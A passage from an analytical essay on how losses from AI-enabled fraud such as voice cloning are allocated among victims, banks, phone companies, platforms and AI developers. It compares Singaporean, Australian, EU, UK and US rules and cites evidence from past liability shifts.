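These courts reasoned quite differently from the court in *Philipp v Barclays*. Whether a loss is insured is a separate question from whether a bank must refund it. An employee who willingly makes a transfer has still been defrauded for the purposes of an insurance contract, even if the bank can treat the payment as authorised.

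Many policies now have a separate section for "social engineering" fraud, in which a criminal manipulates an employee into paying. Insurers commonly set a much lower maximum for it, called a sub-limit. A policy that pays up to $5 million for other crimes might pay only $250,000 for this one. With such a policy, Studco would have received at most $250,000 and borne at least $308,868.71 itself. The same sub-limit would cover only a small part of losses like Fideuram's.

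Insurers often also require a call-back, so the policy may pay only if the company, before sending the money, confirmed a change of bank details by calling a number it already had on file. The defendants' law firm in *Thomas* would probably not have met this condition, because the fraudster had supplied the name of the person its staff spoke to. The condition helps prevent fraud, but it makes the insurance less valuable than it looks. A company that doesn't make the call properly isn't covered, and a proper call usually exposes the fraud before any money is lost, so the insurance pays mainly when the check itself fails, for example because a criminal has taken over the supplier's phone number.

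Insurance coverage can also depend on whom the fraudster impersonates. *Court dismisses cyber coverage suit over fraudulent wire transfer* (Souter, 2026) describes a Mississippi law firm that took on a new client who wanted to recover a supposed debt. The client was an impostor, and the firm sent a fraudulent wire transfer. The firm's policy covered social engineering only if the fraudster impersonated an existing client or business partner. A federal court dismissed the firm's claims in March 2026. A company that deals with many new customers should therefore check whether its policy covers fraudsters who pose as new customers.

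The standard crime insurance policy for American banks generally excludes losses from unpaid loans, even those obtained by fraud, except for some specific kinds of forgery and dishonesty. A bank that approves a loan based on AI-made payslips will therefore usually have to absorb any loss or recover it through the interest it charges.

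## Whether phone companies, platforms and AI developers should share the loss

The father who sent 9,000 to a stranger can't find the caller but may be able to identify the companies the caller used. One made the software that cloned his daughter's voice, and another carried the call. If the fraud had begun with a fake advertisement, a social media company would have been paid to show it. Banks complain that refund rules ignore these companies, and a few governments have started to include them.

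### Why hardly anyone sues the maker of the printer

Counterfeiters need equipment and paper too, and many use ordinary scanners and printers. Yet a shop left with a fake $20 note has little reason to sue a printer maker, because it would have to prove which make of printer produced the note just to recover $20. The maker sold a general-purpose machine, perhaps years earlier, and never learned what its owner printed. Equipment makers also block the copying of banknotes voluntarily, so they didn't need the threat of liability to do it. The Bank of Portugal did sue Waterlow, but Waterlow had printed the notes itself and had a contract with the Bank.

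An online voice-cloning company generates the fake on its own computers and typically has the customer's account details, the uploaded recording and the script. A social media company can take down a reported advertisement, and a phone company can block a number that scammers use. The losses are also often large enough to be worth a legal dispute.

Being easy to find doesn't make a company the cheapest cost avoider, though. The voice-cloning company may know the script but not whether its customer is a criminal or a film producer. The phone company normally doesn't listen to the call. The bank sees an unusual payment but not the reason for it. The main argument for dividing the loss is that each company has part of the evidence, but this also makes it hard to decide how much each should bear.

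### Singapore: the bank first, then the phone company

In October 2023, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates phone companies, proposed the Shared Responsibility Framework. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Singapore's authorities knew of no other country at the time that made phone companies bear scam losses. The framework took effect on 16 December 2024.

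The authorities call the framework's structure a "waterfall". According to IMDA, the bank's conduct comes first. If the bank breached any of its duties, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments, it should pay. If the bank fulfilled them all, the phone company's conduct comes next. Its duties include running an anti-scam filter over all text messages. If both fulfilled their duties, the victim gets nothing.

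Suppose a customer loses S$20,000 after following a link in a text message. If the bank sent every notification but the phone company had no filter, the phone company pays the full amount. If both failed, the bank alone pays.

Business Today's *Singapore mulls having banks and telcos compensate scammed customers in full* (2023) gives the authorities' reasons for the order of liability. Phone companies come second because they only provide the infrastructure for the messages. A fixed order also makes it simpler to decide who pays, since nobody has to work out whether the bank was 60% or 70% to blame.

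This simplicity weakens the incentive for phone companies. Suppose a faulty filter lets through 100 scams that cost S$10,000 each, and the banks breached a duty in 30 of them. The phone company pays S$700,000 of the S$1 million, although its filter failed every time. Its incentive to fix the filter therefore grows as banks breach their duties less often.

A bank that fulfils all of those duties owes nothing under the framework, so it matters a great deal what they are. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* notes that the authorities added a duty of fraud surveillance after consulting the public. Without that duty, a bank could have sent a notification for each payment while a criminal emptied the account, and still have owed nothing.

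The framework covers only a narrow set of frauds. IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) describes it as covering unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, in which a criminal poses as a legitimate organisation to steal login details. It leaves out:

- payments that the victim made, such as those in investment and romance scams
- scams that use malware to take control of a phone
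- cases in which the victim read a code out to a caller, instead of entering it on a fake website.

The framework covers losses from an AI-written text message that leads to a fake banking site, but not the father's loss, because he made the payment himself. It also doesn't require social media companies or AI developers to share the loss. The framework is a set of guidelines under which, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the authorities "expect" firms to pay.

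### Australia: duties for three industries

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in 2025, covers social media companies as well as banks and phone companies. The government designated parts of the three industries on 22 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026).

Companies in these industries must take reasonable steps against scams. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) groups their duties under governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response. When the law passed, the finance industry association AFIA said in *Parliament passes Scams Prevention Framework* that, for example, banks might have to confirm the identity of payees, phone companies might have to disrupt numbers used for scams, and social media companies might have to verify advertisers.

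A company can face a civil penalty of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages, as Gilbert + Tobin explain. Most victims would presumably complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) instead, which is free. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* describes AFCA as the single outside body for scam complaints against all three industries.

Suppose the father lives in Australia and loses A$9,000 after the phone company left a known scam number active and the bank ignored earlier reports about the receiving account. If AFCA holds the bank 60% responsible and the phone company 40%, they pay A$5,400 and A$3,600. But if both had taken reasonable steps, he could bear the whole loss, because the framework, unlike the British scheme, does not generally entitle victims to a refund when nobody broke a rule.

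The government has proposed an exception under which companies would automatically refund verified losses of less than A$3,000 without a full investigation. Like the counterfeit rule, this would avoid spending more on a dispute than the amount at stake, but companies would bear the loss instead of victims. It might also attract first-party fraud, because someone who falsely claims a loss of A$2,900 would face less scrutiny than someone who claims A$3,100.

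Sharing the loss also requires someone to identify every company involved. Galvin and Kiley warn in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules* that victims will probably ask their bank for the money without helping it find the platform or phone company where the scam began. The father knows his bank but may not know which network the fraudster called from, particularly if the number on his screen was false. A single complaints body helps, but the bank still needs evidence before it can pass on part of the loss.

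Australian victims cannot yet rely on most of this. Companies had to join AFCA by 1 September 2026, but most duties start on 31 March 2027, and ASIC expects others to start by the end of that year. The government is still developing the detailed industry codes. Rules dated 31 August, in the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), exempt some businesses and define tests based on revenue and the number of active Australian users, presumably to spare smaller platforms. Developers of voice-cloning tools are not a designated industry.

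### European Union: when a platform must repay the bank

Under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, the victim claims from the bank, which may then recover the money from an online platform. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the regulation on 1 December 2026 and that the final vote is due on 14 December.

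Article 78(1a) of the text published by the Council of the EU makes a platform repay the bank if:

- the platform stored illegal content, such as a fraudulent advertisement
- it knew about the content, or knew of facts that should have made the illegality apparent, and did not remove it quickly
- the content led to an unauthorised payment, or to a payment that the bank must refund because someone impersonated it.

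Suppose an advertisement on a social network leads to a copy of a bank's login page. On Monday a criminal uses the page to take €5,000 from a customer. The bank reports the advertisement to the network on Tuesday, as the regulation requires, but the network leaves it up until Friday. On Thursday another customer loses €5,000 to the same page. The bank must refund both customers, less up to €50 each, but it can probably recover only the refund for Thursday's loss from the network.

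How much banks recover from platforms will depend on what counts as acting quickly on a report. Lui and Miglionico cite a Singaporean regulator's study in which social media platforms took at least five days on average to act on users' reports of harmful content. In Europe, a platform that slow would probably have to repay banks for many refunds.

A rule that makes liability depend on what a company knows can discourage it from looking for problems. The credit union that received Studco's payments escaped liability because nobody read its warnings. The EU text partly avoids this because a platform can be liable if a "diligent economic operator" would have recognised the fraud from what the platform had been told. But platforms still have no general duty under the text to monitor what they store or to search for signs of fraud.

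Before large platforms show an advertisement for financial services, Article 59b will require them to ask for proof that the advertiser is authorised, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse the advertisement if they receive no proof. However, breaking this rule is not one of the grounds for repaying a bank under Article 78(1a).

The larger gap is that a platform repays the bank only for certain refunds. Suppose a fake video of a celebrity persuades someone to send €40,000 to a fictitious investment fund. Nobody impersonated the bank, so the bank owes no refund under Article 59 and the platform has nothing to repay, even if ten people had already reported the video. If the bank has to refund the victim because it should have suspended a suspicious payment, it can't use Article 78(1a) to recover the money and would have to rely on national law. Yet investment scams account for most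 of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI.

The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament similarly called the platforms' liability "too narrow" in *Win for consumers with new bank liability*. It cited a Reuters investigation, which found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. A company that earns money from scams has less reason to stop them unless it also bears part of the loss.

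In *Shared Liability*, the think tank ECIPE called the plan a "misstep", objecting that it shifts responsibility to industries outside payments. A platform cannot see or stop the payment, but it can see who bought the advertisement and how many users have complained, information the bank usually lacks.

Regulators can also act against platforms directly. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). A fine could push a platform to remove more scam advertisements, but it would not repay people who had already lost money.

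| Scheme | Who may pay | What makes them pay | Would it help the father? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The bank, or else the phone company | Breaching a listed duty | No, because he made the payment |
| Australia, mostly from March 2027 | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms | Failing to take reasonable steps | Only if one of them failed |
| EU, planned | The bank, which may recover from an online platform | For the platform, leaving up illegal content it knew about | No, because the fraud was a phone call |

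Under the EU text, phone companies must take measures against callers who fake a number to obtain payments, but Article 78(1a) does not require the companies to repay the bank. Any claim against them depends on national law.

### A proposal to charge the deepfake supply chain

None of these schemes charges the company whose software was used to make the fake. In an article accepted by the *Asian Journal of Comparative Law* in February 2026, Lui and Miglionico propose dividing the loss among the deepfake's creator, the software's developer and the social media platform that showed the deepfake. They also envisage platforms sharing losses with financial firms.

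Their article focuses on the United Kingdom, where the Online Safety Act 2023 already requires the largest platforms to use proportionate systems against fraudulent advertising. Senior managers may face criminal liability, but the Act does not make platforms liable to the victims.

Lui and Miglionico's proposal bases liability mainly on negligence. A developer or platform would pay if it failed to manage foreseeable risks or to use adequate verification, and its share would depend on how much it contributed to the fraud. Developers would have to get consent before processing the voice or image of an identifiable person, and mark what their tools produce. Platforms would have to check that financial advertisers are authorised. Both would also need a licence before releasing their software.

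Lui and Miglionico combine this liability, which would compensate victims after a fraud, with the consumer duty, a British rule that requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The duty applies along the chain from the firm that designs a financial product to the one that sells it, and each firm's responsibility depends on its role. To help prevent fraud, they would use the duty to make firms test AI systems before deployment, monitor the results, and report fraud and harmful content to others in the chain.

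The duty is hard to apply to a voice-cloning company, because the company is usually not a financial firm and the father is not its customer. Lui and Miglionico acknowledge that the duty is mainly a principle of financial regulation and does not apply to every industry. It could make the father's bank take more care, but Parliament would have to extend it before it could bind the developer.

It is also unclear how the loss would be divided. Lui and Miglionico describe a livestream in June 2024 that used a deepfake of Elon Musk to collect $50,000 in cryptocurrency within two hours. The fraudsters showed it on YouTube channels they had renamed to look like Tesla's, and a QR code took viewers to the investment offer. The video was only one part of the deception, and the proposal gives a court no way to decide whether the developer of the AI used to make it should pay 5% of the loss or 50%.

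How much victims recover, and from whom, also depends on who covers the fraudsters' share. Suppose a court assigns 60% of a $50,000 loss to the fraudsters, 30% to the platform and 10% to the developer. If each pays only its own share and nobody finds the fraudsters, the victims get back $20,000. If the victims can claim the full amount from any of the three, the developer might have to pay $50,000 even though the court assigned it only 10% of the loss. Lui and Miglionico favour proportionate shares, but they also rely on EU product-liability law, which lets victims claim the whole amount from any one of several liable companies.

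The proposal suits fake advertisements better than the father's case. It covers platforms such as Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. An ordinary phone call involves no social media platform, and phone companies would not have to pay under the proposal. That leaves an anonymous caller and the developer of a tool that the father probably can't identify.

### Is a convincing voice clone a defective product?

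Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Lui and Miglionico argue that makers of deepfake software are therefore covered and can be held accountable for victims' losses.

This argument has two problems. The first is that the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not purely financial losses. The father could claim under it if a faulty battery burned down his house, but not if a cloned voice persuaded him to send €9,000. American product-liability law generally has a similar limit.

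The other problem is that the software worked as intended. A voice generator is not defective because its voices sound real, any more than a printer is defective because its colours are accurate. A victim could argue that the defect was a missing safeguard, for example that the tool cloned a stranger's voice without asking for evidence of consent. That argument is more plausible, since the directive takes foreseeable use into account, but the victim still wouldn't recover the €9,000.

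Negligence law can cover financial losses, but usually only if the two sides have a close enough relationship. Lui and Miglionico cite *Santander v CCP Graduate School* (2025), an English case about a bank whose customer's account was used by fraudsters. Once alerted, the bank could foresee harm to other people, but its relationship with them was not close enough to create a duty of care. A developer that never dealt with the father or handled his money would also have a good argument that it owes him no duty.

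A developer may still have more control over the danger than that bank did. If it receives three reports that a customer is cloning voices for distress scams and it leaves the account open, it contributes directly to that customer's next fraud. A legislature could make the developer liable in such a case without making it responsible for every criminal who uses its software.

### American proposals on supplying the means of impersonation

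The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed this approach in February 2024. It had just adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. The proposal would extend the rule to the impersonation of individuals and prohibit supplying goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation. The FTC had dropped an earlier version of this prohibition that did not explicitly require knowledge.

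How far the rule reaches depends on what counts as "reason to know". Every developer of a popular voice generator knows that some customers are criminals, and if that were enough, developers would be liable for all fraud committed with their tools. Requiring knowledge of a particular customer would make the rule resemble the EU's for platforms, and a developer that ignores its own data may escape liability. A sensible middle position would count specific warning signs, such as repeated complaints or a script in which a "daughter" begs for bail money.

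The father couldn't sue under an FTC rule himself. The agency would have to bring the case, though it could seek refunds for consumers as well as penalties.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows private lawsuits over tools whose primary purpose is to imitate people's voices or likenesses without permission, but it protects the person imitated. If a scammer cloned a daughter's voice to take money from her father, she might have a claim for the use of her voice, but he would not have one for his loss. A general-purpose service could also argue that unauthorized imitation is not its primary purpose because most of its customers have permission.

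### If criminals can switch to an open model

Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download and run. A criminal who downloads one needs no account, leaves no record with the developer and can remove the safeguards. If liability makes only online services stricter, fraudsters may switch to open-weight models.

Suppose an online service spends $1 on a consent check for each new voice, such as asking the speaker to read out a random sentence. If one voice in 1,000 would otherwise be used in a $5,000 fraud, the expected loss is $5 per voice, and the check is worth its cost if it prevents more than one fraud in five. But if it stops every criminal on that service and 90% of them use an open model instead, it prevents only one fraud in ten, too few to justify the cost.

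So the case for charging online services depends on how many criminals would switch, and nobody has good figures on that. Some would probably lack the skill or patience to switch, although ready-made applications built on open models make it easier. A law could also hold whoever sells such an application responsible for its safeguards.

Charging the developer of the open model is harder to justify, because the developer usually earns nothing from the fraudster and cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Before release, however, the developer can test the model for misuse and decide how much to publish. Lui and Miglionico recommend such tests but accept that later users can get round safeguards. It makes more sense to judge the developer on its release decision than to charge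 it for each later fraud.

### Proving which tool made the fake

The father probably didn't record the call, so nobody can examine the voice. Even a recording may not reveal which generator produced the voice, because there are many generators and phone compression can hide the traces they leave.

Online services could keep records and tell a court or bank whether they had generated a particular recording. This would help with videos in advertisements, which investigators can examine afterwards, but not with an unrecorded call. The services would also have to store a lot of information about lawful customers.

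Courts have occasionally let victims recover damages without identifying the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, without proving which one had made the pills. Each company's liability would depend on its market share. But the companies had all made the drug to the same formula, whereas voice generators have very different safeguards. Dividing fraud losses by market share would charge a company that checks that speakers have consented as much as an equally large one that doesn't, which would remove much of the reason to check.

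Another solution is to let victims claim from a company they can easily identify and leave it to recover from the others. Lui and Miglionico cite such a proposal by Howells and Twigg-Flesner, and the EU will let victims claim from banks, which can then recover from platforms. The father wouldn't have to work out whom to sue. But if the bank can't prove which tool the fraudster used, the developer still pays nothing.

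### Lawful uses and the fraudster's own crime

People also use voice cloning to dub films, record audiobooks and speak again after losing their voice to illness. If developers had to pay for every fraud, these users would pay higher prices or might lose access. The price increase would depend on how often subscriptions lead to fraud, which nobody knows. If one monthly subscription in 100,000 led to a $40,000 loss, covering all such losses would add 40 cents to each subscription, which few users would mind. If the rate were one in 10,000, it would add $4, a large increase for a service that starts at $5 a month.

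This is a good objection to charging developers for every loss, but a weaker one to charging those that omit a cheap safeguard. Banknote detection stops a printer from copying a €50 note and does not affect people who print letters. Similarly, a consent check is a small nuisance for an actor who wants to clone their own voice. It would be a bigger problem for someone who has lost their voice and has only old recordings, so a service would need another way to confirm permission.

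The required safeguards also have to work. Lui and Miglionico treat failing to use digital forensic techniques as gross negligence, which seems too strict when the best detectors still miss many fakes from new generators. Lui and Miglionico also cite experiments in which general warnings about deepfakes made people distrust real videos without making them better at spotting manipulated ones.

Developers can also object that the fraudster, not the software, deceived the father, but that is no reason to exempt them altogether. British banks already refund frauds that they did not commit, and the EU directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability merely because someone else's act contributed to the harm. Any company that compensates the father should be able to recover the money from the fraudster, but a rule about losses is needed mainly for cases in which the fraudster is never caught.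 The fraudster's role does make it important to show what a particular developer could have done to prevent the loss.

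## What happened when losses were moved to banks or merchants

The case for making banks, phone companies or developers pay for fraud assumes that this will lead them to do more to prevent it. Some of the best evidence comes from payments, where rule-makers have tried several liability shifts, which are rule changes that move a type of loss from one party to another. These changes usually applied to everyone at once, so it is hard to know how much fraud there would have been without them.

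### Disputed cash-machine withdrawals

In 1980 Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer in New York, disputed two cash-machine withdrawals totalling $800, saying she had been at work at the time. Citibank relied on its computer records, but the court believed Judd. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer had authorised it.

British banks mostly refused such refunds, insisting their systems could not be wrong. In 1992 John Munden, a police officer, complained to the Halifax, a building society, about six withdrawals totalling £460 that he had not made. The Halifax maintained its system was secure, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let a defence expert examine its computers.

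That expert was Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he showed that criminals exploited simple weaknesses, such as dishonest staff and receipts that showed the full account number, and rarely broke the banks' codes. Anderson found that American banks spent less on security than British banks but suffered less fraud. He thought American banks spent the money more effectively because they had to pay for their mistakes, while British banks grew careless because they could blame the customer.

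Comparing two countries cannot prove this, because their banks and criminals also differed in other ways. But British banks had little reason to record a withdrawal as fraud if they had decided the customer was lying, so Anderson may have understated the difference. His comparison also shows that security spending is a poor measure of whether a liability rule works.

### Chip cards in American shops

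Suppose a thief copies the magnetic stripe of your card onto a blank one and uses it to buy a $600 television. Until 2015, the American bank that issued your card normally bore the loss. On 1 October 2015, the card networks moved counterfeit-card losses to whichever side lacked chip technology. If your card had a chip but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop paid. If the shop could read chips but your bank had not given you a chip card, the bank paid. (Petrol stations got several more years to upgrade their pumps.)

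A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied stripe is not enough to pass a chip reader's check. The card network Visa reported that the number of American merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from fewer than 400,000 in September 2015 to about 3 million by mid-2018. It also reported that counterfeit losses at merchants with chip readers had fallen by about three-quarters.

Meanwhile, online fraud grew. A chip does not protect an online purchase in which the customer types in the card number. The Federal Reserve's 2018 study of payments fraud gives these figures for the first full year after the shift:

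| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | –$0.77 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +$0.40 billion |

The figures don't measure how many criminals moved online. Online shopping was growing quickly, so online fraud would probably have grown anyway. It is also unclear from Visa's figures how much of the fall at upgraded shops was due to the liability shift. Some shops would have bought chip readers without it, and some criminals probably moved to shops that had not upgraded. A proper test would have needed similar shops or regions where the old rule still applied.

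In Britain, where chip cards have been standard since the mid-2000s, purchases made without the physical card accounted for 71% of card fraud losses in 2025 (£423.5 million of £594.9 million), according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). These figures show that such purchases remain vulnerable once cards are hard to copy, but not how much of the fraud moved there from shops.

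When a criminal uses a stolen card number online, the merchant usually bears the loss. Issuing banks therefore benefited when fraud moved online, even if total fraud did not fall.

This fits Levitin's criticism that card networks put losses on the party least able to leave the network, here merchants, who can hardly refuse cards. Levitin argued that networks set fraud rules to attract banks and cardholders and to increase card use, rather than to minimise fraud.

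The early months of the American shift support part of this criticism. Some shops had already bought chip readers but could not use them until payment companies certified their systems, and in the meantime they paid for purchases made with counterfeit cards. In 2016 Visa stopped banks from passing on counterfeit losses below $25 and limited how many each bank could pass on per account. But banks that failed to issue chip cards also bore losses, and shops could buy chip readers that stop most copied cards, while the father who hears his daughter's cloned voice cannot buy any equally effective protection.

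### How much British victims get back

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that firms in the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Firms outside it refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

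Frontier Economics estimates that payment firms as a whole refunded 54% of losses before the rule and 65% afterwards. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a much higher rate of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026. But that rate excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, and firms found only about 301,500 of 438,300 claims eligible. The regulator also cites a 61% refund rate for 2024 from the banks' trade body, but warns that the two rates are not directly comparable. Frontier Economics' figures are a better guide to the improvement because they use the same measure before and after the rule.

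The trade body's figures cover more kinds of payment, such as payments abroad and those by large companies. They also include money that banks recovered from the fraudster's account. The table combines data from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) with later figures from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| UK authorised payment fraud | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
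|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 232,000 | 231,000 | 248,000 | 138,000 |
| Losses | £460 million | £484 million | £576 million | £316 million |
| Share returned to victims | 62% | 56% | 61% | 65% |

On this broader measure, victims got back about the same share of their losses in 2025 as in 2023. The new rule helped people whose payments it covered, but losses on other payments were growing.

How much victims recover also depends on their bank. After the rule took effect, firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses. Differences in how firms record claims explain part of this range, but Frontier Economics also found real differences in how they treat customers. Firms in the old code deducted the optional excess of up to £100 in 53% of cases, while other firms deducted it in 93%. The share of claimants identified as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms.

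The £85,000 limit on refunds has mattered less than the regulator expected. It covers more than 95% of the value of eligible losses, while the regulator predicted 90%. Some banks voluntarily refund part of the losses above the limit.

### Whether the British rule reduced fraud

To measure the effect on fraud, Frontier Economics obtained monthly data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule, October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the months in between, when firms knew the rule was coming and may have been preparing for it.

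Frontier Economics found that losses were 21% lower after adjusting for the usual summer peak, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116. Victims often report a fraud long after they have paid, so Frontier counted only frauds reported within six months to avoid making the most recent months look better than they were.

The rule changed for every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. It looked instead at whether fraud fell most where firms had most to lose under the new rule. Among the five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their transactions, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the rate fell by at most 23%, and at some it did not fall.

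You would expect this pattern if the rule worked, but it could also arise without it. Suppose a criminal gang used one small firm's accounts heavily in 2023 and then moved on. The firm's fraud rate would start very high and then fall sharply, whether or not the law changed. Firms with weak controls were also likely to catch up eventually.

The interviews give more persuasive evidence about the cause. Before the rule, receiving banks rarely paid for authorised fraud. Once they had to share the cost, many improved their monitoring of incoming payments. One firm outside the old code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in a programme that included machine-learning models, payment holds and clearer warnings. Firms in the code more often said that the rule sped up work they had already planned. Firms may have exaggerated their response to please a regulator,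 but they also had reason to complain that the rule achieved nothing.

The trade body's figures seem to contradict this fall, since they show losses rising 19% in 2025. In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) attributes the discrepancy to timing. It counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. A payment to a fake investment fund in early 2024 may therefore have appeared in UK Finance's figures only in 2025. Investment scams account for about two-thirds of the 2025 increase, so the difference in timing explains much of the discrepancy.

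UK Finance also notes that Frontier Economics' method misses many investment and romance scams, because victims may take more than six months to notice them. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments. The £73 million fall is therefore mainly evidence about frauds that victims discover quickly, such as the one against the father, who learned the truth within an hour.

The scheme covers individuals but not larger companies, so we can also roughly compare UK Finance's figures for personal and non-personal accounts. Between 2023 and 2025, losses on personal accounts rose by about a third, from £376 million to £501 million, while losses on business and other non-personal accounts fell from £83 million to £76 million. Without investment scams, personal losses rose 7% and non-personal losses fell 22%. If the refund rule were the main influence on fraud, you would expect the opposite.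 But the personal figures include payments abroad, which the scheme does not cover, and a receiving bank that closes a criminal's account protects companies as well as consumers. The comparison is too crude to refute the evaluation, though it is a reason for caution about the 21%.

Delayed reporting is a weaker explanation for the latest increase. In the first half of 2026, losses were 22% higher and cases 25% higher than a year earlier. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, and most people presumably notice that within weeks. The fall in the first year may not have lasted. But the regulator's count of eligible claims was fairly steady, with 58,400 in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the growth may therefore be in payments the scheme does not cover.

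None of these figures separates AI-enabled fraud from the rest. Frontier Economics thinks better AI tools would probably have increased fraud without the rule, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million a year. UK Finance counts two types of impersonation scam separately. These seem closest to voice cloning, and both have been shrinking. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, but most of that decline came before the refund rule.

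### Fraud that moved to payments the scheme does not cover

If banks watch one type of payment more closely, a criminal can ask the victim to use another. Three types that the scheme does not cover have grown quickly:

- **Payments abroad.** Losses were fairly stable at £23 million to £28 million a year from 2020 to 2023, then rose to £50 million in 2024 and £70 million in 2025.
- **Transfers within the same bank.** Losses rose from £2.6 million in 2023 to £9.2 million in 2025. The number of payments rose more than tenfold, from 1,646 to 17,959.
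- **Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.** Frontier Economics puts losses at about £59 million in 2023 and £153 million in 2025, though it had to scale up figures from 13 firms.

The consumer group Which? (2026) saw the growth in same-bank and international transfers as a sign of increasingly sophisticated AI-driven scams. Banks' new controls may also have contributed, because losses on payments abroad began to rise in 2024, when many banks were preparing for the rule. Most of the people and organisations Frontier Economics interviewed believed criminals had at least partly changed their methods in response.

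Losses from payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are weaker evidence of displacement, because they were already growing steadily in 2023, as was cryptocurrency use. Many of these losses are already in Frontier Economics' figures for Faster Payments, because the victim first makes an ordinary British transfer to the exchange. Adding the crypto losses to the evaluation's total would count some of them twice.

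Same-bank transfers are the easiest gap to explain. A criminal who opens an account at the victim's bank can receive the money without using Faster Payments. The amounts are still small, but a bank that holds both accounts can see the whole payment and has at least as good a chance of stopping the fraud as two separate banks would.

### Less fraud, displaced fraud and the same fraud paid for by someone else

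If a bank refunds a customer who lost £1,000 to fraud, the loss moves to the bank and the criminal keeps the money. A higher refund rate therefore does not show that a rule has reduced fraud. The table separates the effects, using the evaluation's annual estimates.

| Effect | Estimate | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Less fraud on covered payments | £73 million | Customers gain £34 million and payment firms £39 million |
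| Same fraud, but firms refund more of it | £39 million | Customers gain and firms lose the same amount |
| More fraud on personal payments abroad | £39 million, of which the rule caused an unknown share | Mostly victims lose, since firms need not refund them |
| Extra spending on prevention and administration | £44–56 million | Payment firms lose |

Under the refund rule, payment firms pay about the same in refunds overall as they did before. They refund a larger share of losses, which costs them £39 million, but save about the same amount because there is less fraud to refund. The change for individual firms ranged from a saving of £14 million a year to an extra cost of £18 million. At one firm, extra refunds cost 2.6% of revenue.

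The rule saves £73 million a year and costs £44–56 million, for a net benefit of £17–29 million. This excludes the extra £39 million in refunds, which move money from banks to victims and so are not a net benefit to society in money terms, although a pensioner probably suffers more from losing £40,000 than a bank does.

That result depends heavily on its assumptions. Frontier Economics adds £18 million for frauds that victims had not yet reported, assuming that these fell in the same way. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million increase in fraud on payments abroad, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. If the rule caused only half of the increase, there is still a net gain. Frontier Economics concludes that the overall benefit is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

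This calculation leaves out the cost of delaying or blocking genuine payments. Banks told Frontier Economics that they now hold risky payments and question customers more often, particularly when a payment involves cryptocurrency, goes abroad or comes from a customer who seems vulnerable. The evaluation does not estimate this harm, but it found no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less. Before the scheme began, the regulator had estimated the cost of such delays at £6–25 million a year. Subtracting that from the net benefit of £17–29 million gives a range from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million.

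A customer whose house purchase fails because a bank held the payment could lose far more than the average delay costs. Knowing how many held payments are genuine would help show whether banks hold too many.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026.

### Whether customers became less careful

The Payment Systems Regulator reports "no indication of people being significantly less cautious", although many payment firms had predicted that refunds would make customers less careful.

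Its evidence is the share of claims that firms reject because the customer was grossly negligent. That share was 3% in the first 18 months and 2%, or about 1,700 claims, in the first quarter of 2026, one of the lowest rates since the scheme began.

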